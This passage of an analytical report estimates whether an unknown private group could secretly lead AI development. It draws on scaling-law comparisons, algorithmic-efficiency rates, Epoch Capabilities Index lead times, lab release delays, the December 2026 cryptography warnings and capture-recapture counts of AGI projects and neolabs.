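|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7 |

A group working at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had to detect a 1% difference, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. Hoffmann's team used about 10²³ FLOP in its experiments.

A new method can even look worse than the old one at small scale. If the fitted lines for the transformer and the LSTM continued down to very small runs, they would cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, or a hundredth of a second on one H100, and the LSTM would do better below that point. Another method's crossing point could be at 10²¹ FLOP, and a group with a few chips would abandon it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes scale-dependent improvements that brought little benefit or did harm in small experiments,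 and cites this as evidence that some advances only work well at large scale.

The opposite mistake, trusting a small-scale result that doesn't hold at larger scale, is more dangerous for a group that already believes in its theory. The 2020 rule came from small models, and later researchers traced its error partly to the models' size. Forethought gives the example of filtering poor text out of training data. One study found that filtering improves models trained with little compute but becomes harmful as compute increases, until it is best not to filter at all.

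Inventors can also make their own method look better by tuning it more carefully than the one they compare it with. Researchers long thought that the older optimiser was much worse for transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small gap when it was used with the right settings. Combining gains that were measured separately can also mislead. When Gundlach and colleagues measured four post-2017 changes one by one, the gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but making all four changes together gave only 1.33. A private group with a dozen promising small results could make the same error many times over.

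A careful group can reduce these risks by testing at several sizes and comparing the slopes. This need not take much hardware, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. But they had to extrapolate a long way to draw conclusions about large models, and so would a private group with the same hardware. It could know that its method had the better slope up to 10¹⁷ FLOP without knowing whether that slope would hold at 10²⁵.

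### How many years a better algorithm is worth

Suppose a group does have a method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute, and keeps it secret. Meanwhile its rivals improve their own algorithms, so that the compute they need for a given result falls by a factor g each year. After t years they have gained a factor of gᵗ, so they match a secret advantage of a after

t = ln a / ln g years

The answer depends heavily on g. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and modelled it as

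capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k as 0.168 from three families of Meta's models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times a year. Depending on the family they used for k, the answer could be anything from 1 to 50. They also assumed that the rate was the same for small and large models, because they had too little data to test this.

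MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest rates. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the smallest training compute needed for a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but single levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

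In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic said that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, and that newer models score well partly because developers train them towards the tests. The critic still agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. The post explains that followers can train on a stronger model's output and already know that the result is possible. Rivals of a hidden group would have neither advantage, so MIRI's rates probably underestimate how long the group's secret would last.

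Byrnes gives a much lower rate for the core learning algorithm alone. Excluding the transformer, he thinks it has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He argues that if the transformer's advantage grows only because models get bigger, the usual method still counts this as algorithmic progress, even in years when nobody improves an algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the remaining gain may come from better training data. It also notes that changing some assumptions can move the estimates by almost a factor of ten.

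The next table shows what a tenfold secret is worth at each rate. The last column allows for rivals who also buy more chips, so g × 4.1 replaces g in the formula. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold as the yearly growth in training compute for notable models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency, g | Years to match a tenfold advantage, compute fixed | Years if rivals' compute also grows 4.1-fold a year |
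|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If rivals' compute stayed fixed, a secret tenfold advantage could last anywhere from seven months to almost nine years. It would last less than a year and a half if their compute kept growing at the recent rate, even if their algorithms hardly improved. A hundredfold advantage would last twice as long in every row.

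Large laboratories may have secrets of this size too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds methods that save compute, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and once in a while 10. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. But a tenfold secret gives no lead over a rival that has made an equally large unpublished discovery.

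### Starting with less compute

The table assumes that the group starts with as much compute as its rivals. If it has a fraction r of a rival's compute, its lead becomes

lead = ln(a × r) / ln g

A group with a hundredth of a rival's compute (r = 0.01) needs a method a hundred times as efficient to match the rival. If g = 3, a method ten times as efficient would leave the group 2.1 years behind, and one a thousand times as efficient would put it 2.1 years ahead.

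Very few discoveries have been that large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. A group that had kept the transformer to itself that year, with a hundredth of the compute of a rival using LSTMs, would have nearly matched the rival.

Scale also affects how long a rival would take to find the same method. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent innovation becomes easier to notice as compute grows, because even a poor version of it beats a carefully tuned older method. The laboratories with the most chips would then be the most likely to rediscover it and would gain the most from it. A small group could try to raise money for more chips first, but it would have to persuade investors with results from small tests.

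### Systems of a different kind

All of these studies are about neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, and nearly all of the measurements are of language models. The slopes for transformers and LSTMs are not evidence about a system that learns in some other way. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, a hundredfold shortage of compute would hardly matter to whoever discovered it.

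Byrnes expects such a system to get its abilities without relying on training data, which would remove another advantage of large companies. He also expects training to need little computing power, so researchers could try new versions much faster than they can with language models. Small tests would be less misleading, because the small system would be the finished one and nobody would have to extrapolate. A group that claimed to have such a method could demonstrate it on the hardware it already owned. If the group said that demonstrating the method required a far larger computer, the usual problems of scale would apply.

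## How far apart the tested laboratories are

The only direct measurements of how long an AI lead lasts cover laboratories that release their models, because outsiders can test each model and know its release date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, because the old tests are now too easy and the early models would have scored almost nothing on the new ones. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Not every model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new test is, so models that took only one of the two can also be compared.

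The formula comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics used for school exams. Epoch AI models a score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α were 0.1, a model two points more capable would score 55%, and one 50 points more capable would score over 99%. At that level the benchmark can hardly tell good models apart, so Epoch has to rely on harder ones.

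Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and questions known to be faulty do not lower a model's score. For many older benchmarks, it relies on scores that developers reported themselves.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was 15. At either rate, a two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress.

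The table converts some scores from mid-2026 in this way, using 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points behind the top | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.3 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
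| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 months |

Some of these gaps come from release schedules. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, it was less than a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Most of its five-month deficit appeared when OpenAI released a newer model and Google had not yet.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, a range equal to about ten months of progress. Part of this uncertainty would probably shift every model's score together, so the difference between two models may be known more precisely than either score. Even so, the 0.3-point gap between the top two is too small to show which was ahead.

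### How long first place lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times by the middle of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

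The median time a model stayed first was seven weeks, but this could be too short or too long as an estimate of a typical company's lead. It could be too short because a company can stay first for longer by replacing its own model, as OpenAI did in December 2024 when o1 overtook the smaller o1-mini. But a model also keeps first place until another one beats it, while the lead as defined earlier ends as soon as a rival draws level, so the median could instead be too long.

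The ranking also uses release dates, which is a bigger problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o1 in first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 replaced it on 16 April. But OpenAI had presented o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after the date Epoch gives for o1. The version it released in April differed from the one it had shown, but OpenAI was probably ahead during at least part of the 16 days when Google ranked first.

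First place has continued to change since the summer. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The gap between the first two equals about seven weeks of progress, yet Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days before OpenAI began to release Astra. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. By November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, were tied for first.

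### How quickly open models follow

By the time an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches an older closed one, that level of ability is available to everybody with enough hardware. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5's score on the Epoch index in April 2026, about eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5. GLM-5.2 came within a point of Gemini 3 Pro in June, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro's release. These comparisons cover general benchmarks only, and an open model could lag by more or less on a particular kind of work.

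Smaller models that fit on a single consumer graphics card take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of them were a year or less behind on several measures, including science questions and user votes on Arena. The laboratories' own prices for a given level of performance also fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol on a par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, and OpenAI released Sol less than three months after Astra.

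A private group can therefore get within about eight months of the public frontier by downloading an open model, without any theory of its own. If it builds its system on an open model, it has to show how much of the system's performance comes from its own work.

These lags, like MIRI's catch-up rates, probably understate how long rivals would need to match a hidden group, because the rivals could not learn from the group's system.

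### Q*, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The spread of reasoning models is a useful case because outsiders heard about them before they could test them. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board to warn it about a powerful discovery. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*. Reuters's sources said that the system could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren and that its success had made researchers optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received it. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak", which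 suggests the project was real.

The Reuters story is evidence that OpenAI had a promising project by November 2023, but not that it already had a system as good as o1, which could solve far harder problems than schoolchildren can. The general direction was already public. In May 2023 OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which describes training a model to grade each step of a mathematical solution.

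In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. It published charts showing that accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not explain the training method. It also hid the full chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. The release proves that OpenAI had the capability by September 2024, but does not show when OpenAI first had it.

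DeepSeek followed on 20 November with a preview of its own reasoning model, R1, and said the preview performed about as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests. On 20 January 2025 it released the full model with open weights and a paper describing the method. DeepSeek had trained its existing language model on problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding it mainly for getting them right. The accuracy of an experimental version trained only this way rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The full R1 scored 79.8%, and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%.

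DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after o1-preview, and the complete R1 came a little over four months after it. To turn these intervals into a lead, we would need to know how long each company had the capability before its release. If OpenAI had it for x months and DeepSeek for y months, then

lead = months between the releases + x − y

If OpenAI and DeepSeek held their models equally long before releasing them, OpenAI's lead was ten weeks, measured to DeepSeek's preview of R1. If Q* was already as good as o1-preview in November 2023, which is unlikely, OpenAI waited almost ten months to release that capability. If DeepSeek also had R1 for one month before releasing it, the lead measured to the full R1 was about 13 months. The release dates alone cannot narrow this range.

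Diffusion, the spread of an idea from the group that found it, may have taken less time than the lead lasted. DeepSeek was already doing related work when OpenAI released o1. It had published a reinforcement learning algorithm for mathematics seven months earlier, in February 2024, and later used it to train R1. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately, but accepted that its training data from the web could contain such text.

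The rumours probably gave rivals little help with the method. Many outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible solutions, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did. DeepSeek reported in its paper that it tried both that kind of search and grading individual reasoning steps, without success. The release of o1 gave competitors much better information, since it showed that long chains of thought worked and that more reinforcement learning improved them.

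A private group that announced nothing would not give its rivals that proof. If the group's idea was as far from their existing work as Byrnes believes the brain's algorithm is, the rivals would probably need much longer than DeepSeek did. If several rivals were already close to the idea, as DeepSeek was, the group might gain only a few months by staying silent.

### How long laboratories hold models back

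The internal-public gap is the time between a laboratory first having a capability and releasing or announcing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Some people had already used it without knowing, because Microsoft put it in its Bing search engine in February but did not confirm this until OpenAI's announcement. The August 2022 model still needed months of tuning and safety work, so it was not quite the system that customers received.

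Our estimate of GPT-4's lead grows when we count the time each company had its model before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 7 months before releasing it, and Claude 3 Opus came out 12 months after that release. If Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to match GPT-4, and Anthropic had it for three months before releasing it, OpenAI's lead was about 12 + 7 − 3 = 16 months. That is the longest lead the Epoch index gives any evidence for, and OpenAI gained it by making a known kind of model larger and better, without a new theory of intelligence.

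OpenAI chose to announce o3 early, nearly four months before customers could use it. Anthropic first gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026, and in April Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. By then, partner organisations were already using it to find and fix software faults, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mythos launched in June, still with restricted access.

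Mythos may also have had effects that were visible in public data. Epoch researcher Luke Emberson found that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The increase is consistent with what Anthropic had said about the model, though other AI systems could have contributed. Without the April announcement, outsiders would have struggled to tell which company's model was responsible.

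In September 2026 OpenAI credited an unreleased model with a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was the first public model with similar mathematical ability, the gap was at least seven weeks. The gap could be much longer, because OpenAI could have had the unreleased model long before it produced these results.

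Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is consistent with these cases, but it remains a guess because companies rarely publish when a capability first appeared, and the cases we can date are mostly ones they chose to talk about. For example, Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach a high level of ability at improving AI. OpenAI also used Astra internally, and its wording does not rule out that an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

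When two laboratories hold their models back for about the same time, the delays cancel out and the release dates give roughly the right lead. A private group that compares its newest system with the best model on sale gets a skewed result, because only the model on sale was held back. If Kokotajlo is right, a group that exactly matched the best public model would be three to nine months behind the best unreleased one, or 3.5 to 10.5 points on the Epoch index at 14 points a year. The group cannot see how far it still has to go unless laboratories share internal results, as OpenAI did with its training curves in November.

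### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other US government bodies warned that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies added that the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the companies or the discoveries, so it was reasonable to ask whether the government knew of an AI result that the public did not.

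Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard even for quantum computers. In its announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic credits unreleased Claude models with the findings. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and at real key sizes it is far slower than existing methods.

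Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. A panel of 21 researchers who reviewed the work said that using it to break today's encryption would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expected others to improve the attack. Three days before the papers appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use.

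Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that it is unclear whether the agencies were referring to this work. The NSA wrote of several companies, and its technical guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Instead, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove older methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. This is an odd response to a paper that slightly reduces confidence in the newer methods. The agencies may know of another result about older cryptography. They may also have combined Anthropic's news with their long-standing advice to prepare for quantum computers.

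Later statements do not support the idea of a secret breakthrough. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets encryption standards, named Anthropic's research on 3 December and said it remained confident in the new encryption methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's advice to switch.

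The public record confirms that unreleased models produced a new theoretical result, which Anthropic has published, but not that any unpublished result lay behind the government's warning. Anthropic said it was publishing "the most impactful" papers, so it may have others that it considers less important. It did not date the discovery in its announcement, so outsiders know the models had this ability by late November but not how long they had had it.

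### Groups without a score

All of these gaps are between organisations that released something, and nearly all of their models are large language models. Most new models that took first place improved on a method that every competitor already had. We would expect frequent changes in first place under those conditions, and they resemble the case in the earlier waiting-time model where AGI takes many small steps.

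A group with a different method might not fit this pattern. To see how little the short gaps change the odds, suppose that someone starts with a 2% belief that a hidden group is years ahead. They think that leads of a few weeks among the public laboratories would be 90% likely if there were no such group and 80% likely if there were one. After seeing the short leads, their probability should be

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.8%

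The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any two likelihoods this close together. The public laboratories would overtake one another every few weeks whether or not someone else had a better private system. Short leads count slightly against a hidden leader because they suggest that progress comes from many improvements that others can find too.

A missing score doesn't indicate that a system is unreleased either. Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, that is marked as unreleased and has no score on the index. But Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, has no score either. Models without enough test results don't get a score, and a group that has never let anyone run its system would not appear in the data.

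Even if a private group took the tests, the index might measure its system poorly. The formula gives each model one number for general capability, which works well when models that are good at one task are usually good at others. A system built on a different theory could be far better than any language model at learning a new job and still do poorly on benchmarks that reward wide knowledge.

The public models still have room to improve on the abilities that matter for AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A private system that met this standard on tasks that Epoch's staff set and marked would be better evidence of a lead than a few extra points on the index.

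## Counting AGI projects, and estimating how many are missed

A group that has never let anyone test its system has no score on any index, but it may still have a website, a company profile or some published code. Researchers have used these traces to count AGI projects. Comparing two counts gives some idea of how many groups are missing from both.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects in 30 countries. According to GCRI's summary, Baum found them by searching 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, Google and Google Scholar.

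Three years later GCRI repeated the work and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. It used the same methods and added two sources, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a website where programmers share code). It also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

GCRI counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any public activity since the start of 2018. A blog post or a change to a website was enough, because the research itself might be private. There were too many projects working only on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to check one by one, so GCRI included only those that said they were trying to build AGI. As a result, the list contains a high proportion of first-principles programmes, including AIXI and several attempts to copy the structure of the brain.

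Thirty-nine of the 72 projects belonged at least partly to private companies and 15 to universities. Seven had no institution behind them. Thirty projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, which for GCRI meant about 50 people or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. For 34 projects, GCRI found no code that outsiders could download or request.

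GCRI also set aside 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. Some may have used the term to attract attention. GCRI accepts that others may have been doing real AGI research for which it found no public evidence. An outsider may be unable to tell a serious unpublished programme from a project that is doing no research.

GCRI used only public information, and it searched mainly in English, so it was especially likely to miss projects that work in other languages. Nine of the projects had links to armed forces, mostly through funding for basic research. GCRI found no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but it says such a programme would probably be classified, and it did not look for secret ones.

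These surveys are out of date. GCRI did most of its second search between June and September 2020, before Anthropic or any of today's neolabs existed. There seems to be no later census of AGI projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI selects by hand, and warns that it is "not a census". A group that has not announced a model is unlikely to appear on such a list.

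### What the first survey missed

GCRI's second search also found 25 projects that had already existed in 2017, 24 of which were still active in 2020. Adding these 25 to Baum's 45 gives at least 70 projects active in 2017, so the first survey missed at least 36% of them.

Of the 39 projects on the 2020 list that had not been on Baum's, 26 came from new sources (14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader). With the 2017 methods alone, GCRI would have found only the other 13. The field grew much less than the two totals suggest, since GCRI's revised counts are 70 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020.

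Most of the missed projects were small. The table compares the sizes of Baum's 45 projects with those of the 70 that GCRI knew about by 2020.

| Full-time staff (approximate) | Known to have been active in 2017 | Missed by the first survey | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 5 to 15 | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| 15 to 30 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| 30 or more | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Baum's methods therefore worked well for large projects and missed about half of the smallest. A group of five people with a new theory of intelligence, like the one Byrnes has in mind, would be in the top row. The zero in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that no more large projects had come to light by 2020.

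Six of the 25 missed projects had left no public trace that Baum could have found. Their websites went online after 2017, but the sites or other sources gave earlier starting dates. Some may have been hiding, while others may just have been slow to build a website. GCRI concluded that about six active projects might be invisible in 2020 as well.

That figure is probably too low, because GCRI could count only the groups that had since gone public. If half of the groups that were invisible in 2017 had gone public by 2020, there were 12 of them in 2017, and if a tenth had, there were 60.

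### Capture and recapture

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, their share of the second catch should be about the same as their share of the lake:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

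which gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ is the number of fish marked, n₂ is the size of the second catch, m is the number of marked fish in that catch, and N is the number of fish in the lake. If the biologists mark 100 fish and later catch 80, of which 20 have marks, they estimate that the lake holds 400.

Two lists of AGI projects can take the place of the two catches, with m as the number of projects on both. For 2017, Baum's list has 45 projects and GCRI's later list has 70. All 45 are on both, so

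N ≈ 45 × 70 / 45 = 70

The formula adds nothing to the count here. GCRI started its second survey from Baum's list, so the longer list included everything on the shorter one. When that happens, the formula always gives the length of the longer list.

Using only the projects that were still active in 2020 gives a slightly higher figure. GCRI found 57 projects that had been active in both years, and 33 of them had been on Baum's list:

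N ≈ 45 × 57 / 33 ≈ 78

The extra eight are projects that closed before GCRI could find them. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects had become inactive by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 he missed. Several other missed projects had probably also closed without GCRI finding them, since it is unlikely that the projects Baum missed were so much more durable.

Even 78 leaves out projects that were active in both years and escaped both surveys. To estimate those, we would need to know how many of Baum's surviving projects GCRI would have found in 2020 without his list. GCRI's totals do not show this. Call the share f, and suppose GCRI found the same share of the surviving projects that Baum had missed. It found 24 of those, so there would have been 24/f in total, and

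N ≈ (45/33) × (33 + 24/f)

The factor 45/33 again allows for projects that had closed. If f is 1, the estimate for 2017 is 78, as before. It rises to 86 if GCRI would have found 80% of the known projects by itself, and to about 110 if it would have found half. All three estimates are reasonable given the data, and the highest is almost two and a half times Baum's count.

All of them are probably too low, because the formula assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 prominent groups and 100 obscure ones, and that two researchers each find 80% of the prominent groups and 10% of the obscure ones. Each researcher has a list of 90. On average 64 prominent groups and one obscure group will be on both lists, so

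N ≈ 90 × 90 / 65 ≈ 125

when the true number is 200. Both researchers found mostly the same prominent groups, so the overlap is large and makes their lists look more complete than they are. Searching the same journals, databases and websites has this effect even if neither researcher sees the other's list.

Capture-recapture can estimate how many findable groups both researchers missed, but groups that leave no public trace don't affect the estimate. If neither researcher could find any of the obscure groups, each list would have 80 names, with 64 in common, and the formula would give 100 even if there were a thousand obscure groups.

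The estimate can be too high if the two lists cover different kinds of group. A list of university projects and a list of start-ups might share almost no names, and dividing by that small number of shared names would give a huge total. The best pair of lists would cover the same kinds of group through unrelated sources, such as company records for one and chip purchases for the other. Both lists could still miss a small group that rented its chips under another name.

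### Counting neolabs

Recent counts cover neolabs and range from 10 companies to 119. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion, as Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley investment firm, counted 119 that had received $94.3 billion since 2024.

Other totals fall between these figures or below them. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*, also from an investor, puts the number at more than 40, with $40 billion raised over three years. Ámbito's *Neolabs* cites a September survey by the fund VC Cafe, which covered ten companies whose latest large funding rounds totalled about $11.6 billion. In January, researchers and investors generally believed there were dozens, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

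| Count | Neolabs | Billions of dollars | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe, in Ámbito | 10 | 11.6 | $1.2 billion |
| The Economist, in Singh | 29 | 23 | $0.8 billion |
| Radical Ventures | 40+ | 40 | up to $1 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | 94.3 | $0.8 billion |

Leonis counts about 4.1 times as many companies as The Economist and 4.1 times as much money. If it had only added small start-ups, the average per company would be much lower, so it must also have included large companies, or larger sums for the same companies. Two of its examples are Mistral, a French developer with annual revenue of about $400 million, and Skild, which builds AI for robots. Investors value each at $14 billion. Both were founded in 2023, so they are probably too old for The Economist's count.

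The totals also depend on which subjects are included. Radical defines a neolab as a start-up that concentrates on long-term technical breakthroughs, usually with founders from leading laboratories or universities, so a neolab could be working on almost anything. Leonis includes companies that design humanoid robots or look for new drugs and materials, along with Chinese firms and businesses that already sell models. Radical estimates that the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, three-eighths of its total. The same share of Leonis's $94.3 billion would be about $35 billion, much closer to The Economist's $23 billion.

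This comparison is rough because The Economist's 29 may also include companies with narrower aims. Still, the choice of subjects could explain most of the gap, and founding dates could explain much of the rest. The totals alone do not show how much each rule contributes. None of these figures counts AGI projects in GCRI's sense, so the difference between 72 projects in 2020 and 119 neolabs in 2026 does not show that more groups are trying to build AGI.

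Neolabs become visible by raising money, so a group that pays for its own research might be on none of these lists. Most of the university and hobby projects in GCRI's surveys would not qualify for them either. Leonis and Radical could compare names and use the overlap in the capture-recapture formula, but a large overlap would mainly show that both follow the same funding news.

Fewer than 35% of The Economist's neolabs (at most ten of the 29) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often only to demonstrate their research. Leonis found that 16 of its 119 companies disclosed any revenue, and that most of their technical milestones were private and hard to compare. Finding more neolabs therefore improves the count, but gives little help in working out which of them is ahead.

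### The chance that the leader is unseen

Suppose that exactly one group in the world is ahead, and that there are k known groups and u unknown ones. If each group is equally likely to be the leader, the chance that nobody has heard of it is

u / (k + u)

With the 72 projects from 2020 and, for illustration, 20 unknown ones, this is 20/92, or about 22%.

But the groups are not equally likely to lead. Let w be the chance that a typical unknown group is the leader, relative to a typical known group. Then

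chance that the leader is unseen = (w × u) / (k + w × u)

If each unknown group is a tenth as likely to lead as a known one, the chance falls to 2/74, or about 3%. If each is ten times as likely, it rises to 200/272, or 74%. The table gives the result for several values, with the number of known groups fixed at 72.

| Unknown groups | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 8% | 45% |
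| 20 | 3% | 22% | 74% |
| 100 | 12% | 58% | 93% |

The number of known groups also depends on the definition. If there are 20 unknown groups and all groups have equal weight, the chance is 41% with The Economist's 29 neolabs as the known groups and 14% with Leonis's 119. The results differ only because The Economist and Leonis count by different rules.

There are good reasons to give unknown groups a low weight. Almost all the projects that GCRI discovered late were small, and small groups usually have less money and fewer chips. The six groups that had been invisible in 2017 each had a small or small-to-medium staff in 2020, and none is a frontier laboratory today. But six is a small sample, and it includes only groups that chose to go public, which a group with a major discovery might not have done.

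One way to set the weights is by staff numbers. If GCRI's first four size classes average roughly 3, 10, 22 and 40 people, and its largest averages 100, the 72 projects had about 1,090 people between them. Twenty unknown groups of three would add 60 people. If every researcher were equally likely to make the decisive discovery, the chance that an unknown group is in the lead would be about 5%. GCRI warns that size may be a misleading measure of ability, and says a small, underfunded group might succeed first by luck. If AGI requires a single insight that needs little compute, counting staff could greatly understate small groups' chances.

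Valuations are no better as a measure. Leonis describes how a neolab's valuation can rise sharply when a well-known researcher joins or investors grow more enthusiastic, even if the public evidence about its research has changed little. The valuation may therefore reflect the founders' reputations more than the lab's results. Groups that nobody knows about have no market valuation to count.

Secrecy can either raise or lower the weight w. A group that believes it has found something valuable has a reason to stop publishing, so successful groups may be more common among silent groups than among those that publish. However, the group may be mistaken, and groups without results have nothing to publish. The effect on w depends on how many silent groups are of each kind, which outsiders do not know.

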